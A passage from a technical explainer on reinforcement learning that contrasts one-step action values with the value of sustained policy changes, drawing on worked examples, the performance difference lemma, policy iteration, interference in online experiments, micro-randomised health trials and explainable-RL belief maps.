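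This agent's rule stays the same even though its behaviour changes completely after one session. The method always holds the agents' policies fixed and measures how they respond to one changed action. It can explain where the −1 comes from for the agent that always rests, but it can't produce the 26.45 that this agent would get from a different rule.

For real systems, the method also needs an assumption about how random events would carry over from the recorded case to the imagined one. Several causal models can fit the same data and still imply different outcomes for the imagined case. The staircase has no randomness, so its figures don't depend on this assumption.

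The order of the two measurements matters too. We could instead measure the part that passes through the state by changing the first action and keeping all the later actions from the record. For the agent that trains at every higher level, the record contains only rests, so this gives −1. Adding it to the 23.8 gives 22.8, short of 26.45. Triantafyllou and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their grid world. On the staircase, it arises because the first training session loses 1 if the agent rests afterwards but gains 2.65 if the agent keeps training.

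## How large is the error, and when is it small?

On the staircase, using the row for one training session to forecast regular training gives −1 instead of 26.45. That case is extreme, because the agent never trains and the alternative never rests. Many alternatives are much closer to the agent's habit, such as training on one more day in a hundred, and for these the row for a single action may be nearly right. The size of the error depends mainly on how often the two policies differ and how far ahead the map predicts.

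### Measuring the gap between two maps

We can treat each row of a normalised map as a probability distribution over places. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

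For the agent that always goes to the library, the normalised café row is 0.1 for the café and 0.9 for the library. For an agent that always goes to the café, it is 1 and 0. The rows differ by 0.9 in each entry, so the distance between them is 0.9. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the overlap instead, which is the sum of the smaller value in each entry. The overlap here is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap.

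The distance also limits how wrong an action value can be. If the reward for arriving in a state is always between 0 and 1, two action values for the same first action differ by at most the distance divided by 1 − γ. In the café example this limit is 9, and no action value can be higher than 10.

### Two copies of the agent

We can find out how far apart the two maps can be by comparing two copies of the agent that start in the same state and take the same first action. The environment's randomness is also the same for both, so they reach the same next state. From then on, one copy follows the habitual policy and the other follows the alternative.

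The copies can share their random choices too. Suppose the habit picks the café on 5% of steps and the alternative picks it on 15%. At each step we draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both copies. The copy following the habit picks the café if the number is below 0.05, and the other copy picks it if the number is below 0.15. Each copy follows its own policy exactly, but they choose differently only when the number falls between 0.05 and 0.15, which happens on 10% of steps. Probability theorists call this a coupling.

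Suppose two copies of an agent start in the same state and each follows its own policy. For any two policies, we can couple the copies' random choices so that they pick different actions in that state with probability equal to the total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities there. Let ε be the largest such probability over all states.

We can again read the normalised map as the probability of where a process stops. While the copies are still together, each round can therefore go one of three ways:

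- with probability 1 − γ, both copies stop, in the same state;
- with probability at most γε, they carry on and choose different actions;
- otherwise, they carry on together and the next round begins.

Sooner or later, the copies either stop or separate. The probability that they separate first is at most γε as a share of γε + (1 − γ). If they stop first, they stop in the same place and contribute nothing to the difference between the maps. This gives the bound:

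total variation distance ≤ γε / (1 − γ + γε).

| Discount factor | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.9, a policy that departs from the habit on 1% of steps has a map at most 0.08 away from the one-step map. At γ = 0.99, the distance can be 0.50, because the copies have many more chances to separate before they stop. Whether the row is safe to use therefore depends on how ε compares with 1 − γ, and a small ε alone isn't enough.

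Lobel and Parr prove the same formula for one policy running in two slightly different environments, such as the real one and a learned model of it. Their argument carries over because changing the policy in a fixed environment also changes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between the two agents' positions remains after each step.

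The simulation lemma, the older result that Lobel and Parr improve on, gives a limit of γε/(1 − γ) in the units used here. At γ = 0.9, that is 0.09 for ε = 0.01, which is nearly as good as their limit. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.9, and for ε = 1 it is 9, although the distance can never exceed 1. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

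### Mistakes the agent can undo

The café example reaches the bound of 0.90 when ε = 1, but falls well below the bound for smaller values of ε. Suppose the alternative is to go to the café on 10% of steps and to the library on the rest. After a first trip to the café, its normalised row is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for the café and 0.81 for the library. The one-step row is 0.1 for the café and 0.9 for the library, so the distance is 0.09, compared with a bound of 0.47.

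The bound is loose here because it ignores the possibility that the copies meet again. The café agent can go anywhere at any step, so two copies that separate are usually back together one step later. The error can reach the bound when a choice is irreversible. Suppose the first action takes an agent to a landing, where it normally stays. Under the alternative behavior, it also stays, except that on 10% of steps it leaves through a one-way door. The one-step map puts all its weight on the landing, while the sustained map puts 0.53 there and 0.47 beyond the door, so the distance between them equals the bound. Lobel and Parr use a two-state environment of this kind to prove that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the environment.

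The same policies can therefore give a large or a small error depending on where they operate. If an agent occasionally takes a different corridor and then rejoins its usual route, the one-step row is a good guide to doing so regularly, but it is a poor guide if the agent occasionally sells its house.

### When the error vanishes

If γ is 0, the map covers only the next state, so the two maps are identical however different the policies are. They are also identical if the first action ends the episode, because the policies then choose no further actions.

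The policies may also agree in every state the robot can reach after the action. Suppose the cleaning robot always picked the kitchen from the hall, instead of half the time, and otherwise behaved as usual. It would still go from the kitchen to the dock and stay there, so the kitchen row of 1 and 9 is right for both policies. The policies differ by 0.5 in the hall, and with ε = 0.5 the formula would allow an error of 0.82. But the robot never returns to the hall, so if we take the largest disagreement only over states it can reach after the first action, both ε and the error are 0.

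Disagreement between the two policies also adds no error where their actions have the same effect. We can replace ε in the bound with the largest total variation distance between the policies' next-state distributions, which is never larger than ε. Two policies that choose different actions at every step can therefore have almost the same map, if those actions lead to nearly the same next-state distributions.

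An action value can be right even if the map is wrong. If the café and the library pay the same reward, going to the café once and going there forever have the same value, although the two maps differ by 0.9.

### Adding up one-step advantages

Bounds limit the error but don't correct it. An exact relation between the two questions does exist for values. Most of the literature calls it the performance difference lemma and credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the action value of a in s minus the value of simply following the habit from s. Let V_π(s) be the value of following the habit π from s, and V_μ(s) the value of following the alternative μ. The lemma is

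V_μ(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_μ[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E_μ is the average over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows μ. The advantages themselves all come from the habit.

The proof uses the fact that each advantage equals the expected reward at that step, plus γ times the habit's value in the next state, minus the habit's value in the current state. When we sum the discounted advantages, the habit's value in each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave the alternative's total reward minus V_π(s₀).

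The staircase agent always rests, so its value is 0 at every level. The advantage of training is therefore just the immediate reward, −1 at levels 0, 1 and 2 and 4 at level 3. An agent that always trains is at levels 0, 1 and 2 on its first three steps and at level 3 from then on. The sum is

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 29.16 = 26.45,

which is the value of always training. The −1 that misled the reader is the first term of this sum. One-step advantages thus answer the question about regular training exactly when we add them up over the states that regular training visits. A single advantage read at level 0 doesn't answer it.

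The weights in the sum (1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29) are the expected discounted visits under the alternative policy, counting the present state. They come from that policy's own successor map, so someone who has only the habit's map has the wrong weights.

### Using the habit's weights instead

A common shortcut is to average the advantages over the states that the current policy visits, since data about those states is available. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, this works only if the two policies lead to similar state distributions, which similar policies can guarantee. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes widely used training methods as choosing the next policy by its average advantage over the current policy's states. This average is a first-order approximation of the real change, and the methods penalise large changes of policy because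 the approximation is only accurate close to the current policy.

On the staircase, the habit visits only level 0, so the shortcut counts −1 ten times and gives −10. This is further from 26.45 than the single advantage was, and it still has the wrong sign.

Kakade and Langford study policy changes that range from small to complete. In their update, the new policy follows a candidate policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. If the staircase agent trains with probability α at every level, its value from level 0 is 10α(5(0.9α)³ − 1), while the shortcut predicts −10α.

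| Probability of training | Shortcut | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| 0.8 | −8.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | −10.0 | 26.45 |

The shortcut is almost perfect for an agent that trains on one step in ten. It hardly ever completes three sessions in a row, so it keeps losing reward on climbs it doesn't finish. Training becomes worthwhile only when the agent trains on at least about 65% of steps, and you can't tell this from the first two rows of the table.

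Kakade and Langford prove a lower limit on the true change for any α:

change ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ Ā − 2B × γα/(1 − γ + γα) ].

Here Ā is the candidate policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and B is the size of its largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one state. The last fraction is the coupling bound with α in place of ε, because the new policy departs from the old one on at most a share α of steps. On the staircase, Ā is −1 and B is 4. With α = 0.01, the formula limits the agent's loss to 0.17, and the actual loss is 0.10. With α = 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 82, but the agent gains 26.45.

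Their paper also explains why more data of the same kind may not help. In one example, two of the three actions move an agent left along a chain of states and one moves it right, towards the goal. An agent that picks actions at random on a chain with n = 50 needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then, any sensible estimate of how to improve the policy is zero. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the agent can restart from states spread across the environment, and so learn about states it would otherwise rarely visit.

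### Estimating "always" from "half the time"

In one well-studied setting, people successfully estimate the effect of a sustained policy from one-step differences. Online companies often test a change by applying it to randomly chosen customers. The obvious analysis compares the treated customers with the untreated ones, but the two groups can affect each other. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from eBay, in which fewer items are left for everyone else if a new search ranking leads the test buyers to buy them up.

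Each arriving customer is a step in a Markov decision process. The state is the remaining stock, and the actions are to treat the customer or not. The company wants to compare two sustained policies by finding how much its long-run average reward would change if it went from treating no one to treating everyone. The data come from a third policy, in which a coin toss decides whether to treat each customer.

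The naive method subtracts the average immediate reward without treatment from the average with it. Farias and colleagues replace the immediate rewards with action values under the coin-toss policy. Each difference is now a one-step deviation: treat this customer, or don't, and then go back to tossing coins. They average the differences over all the states that the experiment visits. (Their setting has no discounting, so an action value counts future reward above the long-run average.)

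Their simplest example has a single rental unit, which is either free or occupied. At each step, either a customer arrives, with probability λ, or an occupied unit becomes free, with probability μ. A customer who finds the unit free rents it with probability p, which treatment raises to p + δ. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and λ = μ = 0.5, the company makes 0.1667 rentals per step in the long run without treatment and 0.1875 with universal treatment, so the true effect is 0.0208.

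The naive estimate, 0.0323, is too high because it ignores that a unit rented now can't be rented to the next customer. The action values include this loss. In the experiment, each extra rental prevents about 0.35 of a later one, so it adds only about 0.65 of a rental overall. The paper's approximate formulas give a relative bias of 50% for the naive method and 3.3% for the new one. Solving the chain exactly gives about 55% and 0.1%. The new method's two figures differ so much because the paper's appendix calculates the action values with the untreated rental probability p, while customers in the experiment rent with an average probability of p + δ/2.

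### Why the bias is small

The general theorem concerns experiments in which treatment changes the next-state distribution by a total variation distance of at most δ in any state. It also needs a mixing assumption, which is that the experiment forgets its starting point at a steady rate. After k steps from any state, the distribution of the current state must be within Cβᵏ of the long-run distribution, for some constants C and β < 1. The bias is then at most

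C′ × r_max × δ² / (1 − β)²,

where r_max is the size of the largest reward and C′ depends only on C. The effect that the company wants to measure can be proportional to δ. Halving a small δ may therefore halve the effect but cut the limit on the bias to a quarter. If the system takes a long time to forget where it started, β is close to 1 and the guarantee is weak.

To prove this, Farias and colleagues expand the long-run reward as a series in δ around the coin-toss policy. The naive method keeps only the first term. Using action values adds the second, which accounts for how a single treatment changes the future when later actions are still chosen as in the experiment. The remaining terms come from treatments acting in combination and are of order δ² or smaller.

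In a simulated rental market with 5,000 states and a true effect of 1.5%, the method had the lowest bias of those compared across 100 runs of 50 million steps each. Its total error, which combines bias and random variation, was also the lowest at every run length. A specialised design that randomises both customers and rental units can do better when customers arrive much faster than units become free.

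A harder test used a simulator of ride-hailing in Manhattan, with about 300,000 requests and 7,000 drivers per day. The treatment was a rule that sent an idle driver instead of one who already had passengers if the extra cost was below a limit. With limits of 30%, 50% and 70%, the true effects were 0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%. Only the new method got the sign right in all three cases. The state space was too large for a table, so Farias and colleagues used a simple formula based on the number of drivers carrying each number of passengers, which adds a bias that the theorem doesn't cover.

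### The price of having no bias

The same coin-toss data can give an unbiased estimate of the effect of always treating. Estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation. One standard approach gives extra weight to the parts of the record that look like the policy of interest. But on average only one in 1,024 stretches of ten customers has all ten treated, so each such stretch needs a weight of 1,024. A single estimate can therefore be far off, even though the estimates average to the right value over many repetitions.

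Cleverer methods reduce this problem but can't remove it. Farias and colleagues prove a lower limit on the variance of every unbiased estimator. The limit is high if a policy of always treating often visits states that the coin-toss experiment rarely visits. They also describe a family of environments in which the ratio of their estimator's standard deviation to the smallest that any unbiased estimator can achieve shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Its relative bias in those environments is at most δ.

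*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study with the Chinese video platform Douyin, illustrates the trade-off. Douyin wanted to test high-definition livestreams, a feature it could give to creators but not to selected viewers. Viewers may watch a sharper stream for longer, but they have limited time, battery and data, so they may then watch less of everything else. In an extreme case, every viewer watches for exactly 30 minutes whatever the quality. The feature then has no effect on total viewing time, but a comparison of individual videos would still favour it.

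The published results come from a simulation calibrated to Douyin's user data, with 100 million viewers. The table gives each effect as a percentage of total watch time without the feature.

| True effect | Naive estimate | Estimate from action values |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| −0.17 | 0.99 | −0.15 |
| −0.50 | 2.95 | −0.49 |
| −1.89 | 9.43 | −1.92 |

The naive estimate has the wrong sign every time. Unbiased off-policy estimates have standard deviations of about 17 to 35 percentage points, so a single one is useless for detecting effects of this size. The estimates in the last column have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 points, but they overstate the smallest effect fivefold.

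That precision depends on a refinement. The basic version adds up each viewer's remaining watch time directly, and its standard deviation is 2 to 3 points. The refined version starts from a rough prediction of the remaining watch time and uses the record only to correct it. It is also much less sensitive to errors in the treatment probability. When the simulation treated creators with probability 0.501 instead of the intended 0.5, the basic version gave the wrong sign for all four effects, while the refined version's estimates barely changed.

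### Why this does not rescue a strong habit

Despite these successes, one-step action values may not be good enough for questions about regular behaviour. The estimate is an average over all the states visited in the coin-toss experiment, and an agent with a strong habit would visit a different mix of states.

We can run the same experiment on the staircase by having the agent train with probability 0.5 at every level. Under that policy, the action value of training minus that of resting is −0.54 at level 0, 0.47 at level 1, 2.72 at level 2 and 7.72 at level 3. Weighting these differences by the agent's discounted visits from level 0 and summing them gives 8.2. This has the right sign, but the true difference between always training and always resting is 26.45. The naive method gives −5.4. Even with data from this experiment, someone who looked only at level 0 would still conclude that training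 is a bad idea.

The estimate is too low because training is not a small treatment. It always leads to a different level from resting, so δ is 1. The Douyin study extends the theory to discounted rewards and bounds the error in estimating one policy's value from another's. For the version that uses one-step action values, the bound is r_max × δ²/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the bound is 1,000 times the largest reward, but no policy can be worth more than ten times that reward. The bound falls below this maximum only if δ is less than 0.1.

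The 8.2 and the −10 are both slopes of the curve that gives the value of an agent that trains with probability α. The 8.2 is the slope at α = 0.5, and the −10, from the always-resting agent, is the slope at α = 0. Either would be the right answer if the curve were a straight line. The error is therefore small for a treatment that changes little, since its curve is nearly straight. On the staircase, the curve falls at first and then climbs steeply, and an agent that almost always rests or almost always trains can measure the slope only at its own end of the curve.

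Farias and colleagues also show how to add higher-order corrections to the estimate. Starting from the agent that always rests, the estimate is −10, and the first and second corrections leave it unchanged. The third raises it to exactly 26.45, because the payoff is three levels up. To calculate that correction, you need to know what training does at levels 1 and 2, and an agent that has always rested at the bottom has no data from either level.

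## When is the one-step question the right one?

One-step action values can be a poor guide to regular behaviour, but many agents use them to decide what to do next. They are the right values to use for explaining such a decision, or for finding a small change that would improve on it.

### Explaining a single choice

Suppose the café agent earns 1 for each arrival at the library and 0.5 for each arrival at the café, and always takes the action with the highest action value. Going to the café is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, because the agent returns to the library afterwards. Going to the library is worth 10, so the agent goes there.

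If someone asks "Why the library now, and not the café?", we can again subtract one row of the map from the other. Going to the library replaces one café visit with a library visit, which makes the agent 0.5 better off. Always going to the café would be worth only 5, which makes the library look even better, but an explanation that cited this figure would describe a comparison the agent didn't make.

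We can explain a bad choice faithfully in the same way. If the staircase agent chooses by action values, it rests at level 0 because one training session would leave it 1 worse off.

This works only if the agent chooses by these values. An agent that simulates five training sessions in a row before deciding has compared sequences of sessions instead. The map must also have the same continuation as those values. If it still describes an old habit, as it did for the café agent with the long replay buffer, subtracting its rows explains a comparison that the agent no longer makes. Explanation methods built on action values depend on both conditions.

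### The policy improvement theorem

One-step comparisons can also lead to a better policy. Let π be the habit and μ an alternative policy that picks the action μ(s) in state s. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, says:

if Q_π(s, μ(s)) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s, then V_μ(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s.

If switching to μ for one step doesn't make the agent worse off in any state, then following μ permanently doesn't either. If the one-step switch is also strictly better in some state, following μ permanently strictly raises that state's value.

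To see why, suppose the agent follows μ for k steps and then returns to its habit. For k = 1, the value is Q_π(s, μ(s)), which is at least V_π(s) by assumption. Following μ for one more step replaces the habit's value, in whatever state the agent has reached, with the value of a one-step switch, which is at least as high. Each extra step of μ therefore never lowers the total. As k grows, discounting shrinks the effect of returning to the habit, and the total approaches V_μ(s). The theorem also follows from the performance difference lemma, because every advantage in its sum is at least 0.

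If no action in any state has a positive advantage, the sum in the lemma can't be positive for any alternative policy, so no policy is better than the habit.

These two facts are the basis of a method called policy iteration. We calculate the action values for the current policy, switch every state to its best action, and repeat with the new policy until nothing changes. With finitely many states and actions, this always ends at a policy that no other policy can beat.

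### Climbing the staircase in four rounds

The staircase agent starts by resting at every level. The table shows what training is worth in each round, before the agent makes any switch in that round. Resting is worth 0 at every level in every round.

| Round | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level that switches to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 35 | 40 | 2 |
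| 3 | −1 | 30.5 | 35 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 26.45 | 30.5 | 35 | 40 | 0 |

In round 1, training has a positive advantage only at level 3, where one session gives a reward of 4. After the switch, an agent at level 3 trains at every step, for a total discounted reward of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. In round 2, training at level 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to level 3, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35. The switch to training reaches level 1 in round 3, where training is worth −1 + 0.9 × 35 = 30.5, and level 0 in round 4, where it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 30.5 = 26.45. In a fifth round, resting would be worth 0.9 × 26.45, or about 23.8, at every level. Training is worth more than that at every level, so the method stops.

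Every comparison in the table is between one-step deviations, but the method still arrives at the policy of always training and its correct value from the bottom level, 26.45. It succeeds because it checks every level and recalculates the values after every switch.

The level 0 column alone gives no indication in the first round of what will happen later. Its value is −1 in each of the first three rounds and changes only when the agent already trains at all three higher levels.

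Failing the theorem's condition is also no reason to reject a policy. The policy of always training fails it at levels 0, 1 and 2 in round 1, yet it is the best policy. A negative advantage in one state rules out a gain from a single deviation there. To show that no policy would bring a gain, we would have to find no positive advantage in any state.

### A field that asks the one-step question on purpose

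Researchers who develop health apps often want to know whether a prompt, such as a suggestion to take a short walk, helps. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt hundreds or even thousands of times for each participant. The trial's policy is the set of probabilities with which the app sends a prompt.

The usual measure, the causal excursion effect, compares sending one prompt with withholding it at one decision point, after the app has followed the trial's policy until then. In this report's terms, the trial's policy is the habit and the prompt is a one-step deviation.

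Researchers make different assumptions about what the app does afterwards. Yu and Qian (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials*, give a general definition that allows any policy for the later prompts. If they measure the outcome before the next decision point, the choice of policy makes no difference because there are no later prompts to consider, just as the habit has no effect on a successor map when γ is 0. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses this immediate version and describes it as the most common one in such trials.

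With a longer outcome window, the analysis has to specify what the app does after the decision being studied. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (Bao, Bell and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the app sends nothing for a set number of later decision points. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) introduced the distal causal excursion effect for outcomes at the end of a study. This effect instead assumes that the app resumes the trial's policy, and it is the closest match to a state-action successor map.

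A continuation without prompts is harder to estimate, because the trial's policy seldom produces one. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with Drink Less, an app for reducing harmful drinking. The trial randomised 349 people every evening for 30 days and sent a prompt with probability 0.6. If the outcome is whether someone opens the app within three days, the window includes two more evenings, and there is an 84% chance of at least one more prompt. An earlier method discards all the cases with another prompt and compensates by giving each remaining case a weight of 1/0.4², or 6.25. Bao and colleagues lose less data by ignoring prompts sent after the person opens the app, since the outcome is already settled by then.

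### When the habit copies the first action

Medical researchers face the same choice. *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'* (Guo, Richardson and Robins, 2021) uses the example of hormone therapy after menopause and the risk of breast cancer. Doctors often prescribe hormones for one year, so a natural comparison is one year of treatment followed by none versus no treatment at all. The published studies it discusses instead compared continuous treatment with no treatment. One-year and continuous treatment are the same in the first year and differ only in what follows.

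Guo and colleagues use one formula for both comparisons. It changes the treatment at one time and then follows any rule the researcher chooses. If the rule is "no treatment", the formula gives the effect of one year of hormones. If the rule is "do whatever you did last time", the first choice continues forever, so the formula compares always treating with never treating.

If the staircase agent had a habit like that and always repeated its last action, a single forced training session would make it train from then on, and the one-step value at level 0 would be 26.45. (The state would have to include the last action, since the habit depends on it.) A one-step deviation is therefore the same as a sustained alternative for an agent that continues whatever it has started.

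Guo and colleagues also cite a result similar to the second half of the policy improvement argument. If the one-step effect is zero at every time and for every possible patient history, then no treatment plan has any effect, whether it is fixed in advance or responds to the patient's condition. As in the staircase example, a zero at one time or for one group of patients isn't enough to show this.

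### An estimate from HeartSteps

HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to move more. Its first trial had 37 participants and lasted six weeks, with five decision points a day, or 210 per person. At each one, the app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6, unless the person was driving, already walking or offline.

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, estimate that a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by about 14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1% to 31%, so the average effect might be zero. The evidence is stronger that the effect faded, from an estimated 66% on the first day to 16% midway through the trial.

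Qian's later analysis tests whether suggestions in the first five weeks helped people form a habit, measured by average daily steps in week 6. The estimated effect of sending one suggestion instead of withholding it was 69 more steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). In a second model, where the effect can change over time, the estimate is 344 more steps a day for a suggestion at the first decision point (−74 to 761), falling by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7).

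Qian takes this as a sign that early suggestions may help people form habits more than late ones do, and recommends more intensive support at the start. That could be right, but both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish it.

These estimates also depend on everything the app did later. It kept sending suggestions in week 6, while participants' steps were being counted. Qian points out that the effect could have been different if the suggestions had stopped after week 5.

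We also can't estimate the effect of constant prompting by multiplying 69 steps by the number of prompts. The first five weeks contain 175 decision points, so this would predict about 12,000 extra steps a day, with an interval from about −19,000 to 43,000. Besides being very uncertain, the estimate assumes that no prompt weakens the effect of another.

### Why the effect depends on the trial's policy

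Qian and colleagues describe two hypothetical schedules, one that sends a prompt every other day on average and one that sends four a day. People on the busy schedule may be so tired of prompts that another one has almost no effect, while people on the light schedule may still respond.

This example concerns what happened before the prompt, not the continuation. A state-action map accounts for the past with a separate row for each state, provided the state includes how tired of prompts the person is. The trial's estimate averages over participants' histories, so it depends on the schedule both before and after the prompt.

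Qian gives a simple model of this burden that includes both. Each prompt adds β to the final outcome, and each pair of consecutive prompts takes away α. If the app sends prompts with probability p, a single prompt has an expected effect of β − 2αp, because the app may also send a prompt at the decision point before it and the one after it, and each of those would take away α. (The first and last decision points have only one neighbour.) If β is 100 and α is 80, the average gain per decision point over sending no prompts is 100p − 80p², which is shown in the last column of the table.

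| Probability of a prompt | Effect of one prompt | Average gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 31.2 |
| 0.8 | −28 | 28.8 |
| 1 | −60 | 20.0 |

Researchers can use the middle column to improve the policy. They should send more prompts if the current probability is 0.1 and fewer if it is 0.8. A probability of 0.6 is nearly right, since the best is 0.625, where the effect of one prompt is zero.

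The main defence of the one-step question is that its answer shows which departures from the trial's policy would help. Bao and colleagues give this as one reason for calling the dependence on that policy scientifically desirable. Their other reason is that a well-designed trial already takes burden and feasibility into account, so any policy that people could use in practice will probably be close to the one in the trial. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, Lin and Qian (2026) similarly argue that the sign and size of the effect in a given context indicate whether the app should send that kind of prompt more or less often there.

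Lin and Qian also note that the effect does not compare prompting at all times with never prompting. The one-step effect gives the right direction for a small change to the policy, but it does not predict the result of a large one. In the table, one more prompt does harm when the prompting probability is 0.8, although constant prompting is still better than none. At 0.1, a prompt is worth 84, which might suggest that moving to constant prompting would gain 0.9 × 84 = 75.6 per decision point. The actual gain is 10.8.

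Even the sign of the effect depends on what the app does after the prompt. If it sends nothing more, the prompt can't clash with a later one, and its effect in this model is 100 − 80p. At p = 0.8, that is 36 instead of −28. An immediate measurement also gives 36 if the harm from two consecutive prompts appears only after the second. Researchers who relied on either result would send more prompts when they should send fewer. The defence therefore works best for effects that cover the whole future under the current policy, as the distal effect and action values do. It also works for immediate effects if one prompt has little influence on how people respond to the next.

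Qian notes that the definition extends easily to other policies, but that estimates may become unstable when those policies differ a lot from the one in the trial.

### Matching the wording to the question

Finishing the sentence "and after that, the agent …" shows which question someone is asking. The question is about a one-step deviation if the agent "carries on as usual", and about a sustained alternative if it "keeps acting the new way".

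| Wording | How the sentence ends | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did it rest just now?" | However the agent assumed when it chose | For an agent that chooses by action values, the values it compared |
| "What if it trained this once?" | Carries on as usual | The row for training |
| "What if it trained for the next five steps?" | Carries on as usual after the fifth | The map for five sessions followed by the habit |
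| "What if it took up training?" | Keeps training | The map for always training |
| "Should it train a little more often?" | Trains slightly more often than before | One-step advantages, averaged over the states it visits |

Words such as "now", "here" and "this time" usually indicate a one-step question, while "always", "from now on" and "as a rule" indicate a sustained one. Activity verbs such as "train", "exercise" or "save" are less clear because people use them for both single acts and habits. If the question is only "What if it trained?", it is best to ask which the person means or to give both answers in full.

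## Which question do published explanation methods answer?

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why a trained agent acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups some of these methods under "expected outcomes". They explain an action by describing the future the agent expects after it, and often compare that future with the one expected after a different action. The survey describes their output as the future states "resulting from an action a from a state s". This description leaves out the agent's later actions, which also help determine most of those states.

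The approach goes back at least to 2018, when *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in Terms of Expected Consequences*, by van der Waa and colleagues, explained an agent's actions by simulating their consequences. Four later methods, from 2019 to 2023, compute one-step deviations, and their formulas correctly specify how the agent acts afterward. But the papers' captions and summaries often name only the first action, so readers who skip the formulas can easily mistake the output for a forecast about a different way of behaving.

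### Belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to explain an agent's actions by what it intends, because people explain most everyday actions that way. Their belief map H is a state-action successor map that the agent learns alongside its action values. In the Q-learning version, the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and makes the update

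H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ],

where a\* is the action with the highest Q in s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The map therefore counts pairs of states and actions, starting with the present pair at weight 1.

As with other Q-learning rules, the continuation is greedy, meaning that the agent takes its top-rated action at every later step, however much it explored during training. A second version of the method adds up the visits in recorded episodes, so its continuation includes the agent's exploratory moves.

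Suppose the staircase agent has explored so little that resting is still its top-rated action at every level. Its belief map for training at level 0 has 1 for training at level 0, 0.9 for resting at level 1 and 8.1 for resting at level 0. The action labels show that the agent goes back to resting. But the published pictures colour only the states, not the later actions, so the same row becomes 9.1 for level 0 and 0.9 for level 1.

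In one place, Yau and colleagues describe their target as the probability of each later state given s, a and the policy π. But when they define H in words, they mention only the first action, and in a caption they describe the colours as expected visits "if the agent hits".

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent if multiplying its entries by the rewards and adding them up gives the action value:

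Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; x, b) R(x, b),

where the sum runs over all states x and actions b. They prove that H and Q are consistent after every update if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action.

The proof is by induction. Both sides start at 0. Each update moves Q towards r + γQ(s′, a\*) and H towards 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*), by the same fraction η. Multiplying the second target by the rewards gives the first, so the two sides stay equal.

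On the staircase, a first training session with η = 0.1 raises the belief-map entry for training at level 0 to 0.1 and lowers its action value to −0.1. The two agree because the reward is −1, but both are still far from their final values of 1 and −1. The theorem guarantees that the map matches the agent's values at every stage of learning, but not that either is accurate.

The zero start matters because visits can't account for any other starting value in Q. If Q starts at 5 and H at 0, the two disagree until learning has removed the effect of the 5. A randomly initialised belief map can still become accurate eventually, but it isn't guaranteed to match Q during learning. Neural networks start from random weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

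Yau and colleagues warn that if their system fails, it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and they say their proofs rule this out for table-based Q-learning. The proofs do rule out a mismatch between H and Q, but a reader can still attribute the wrong intention to an agent with consistent tables by taking the row for training as the agent's evaluation of regular training.

### Why the agent has to store the map

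An action value is a single number, and many different futures can produce it. Yau and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that first moves up or down and then makes one more move, which earns at most 2 on either branch, so both first moves are worth 2. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which branch the agent expects to take.

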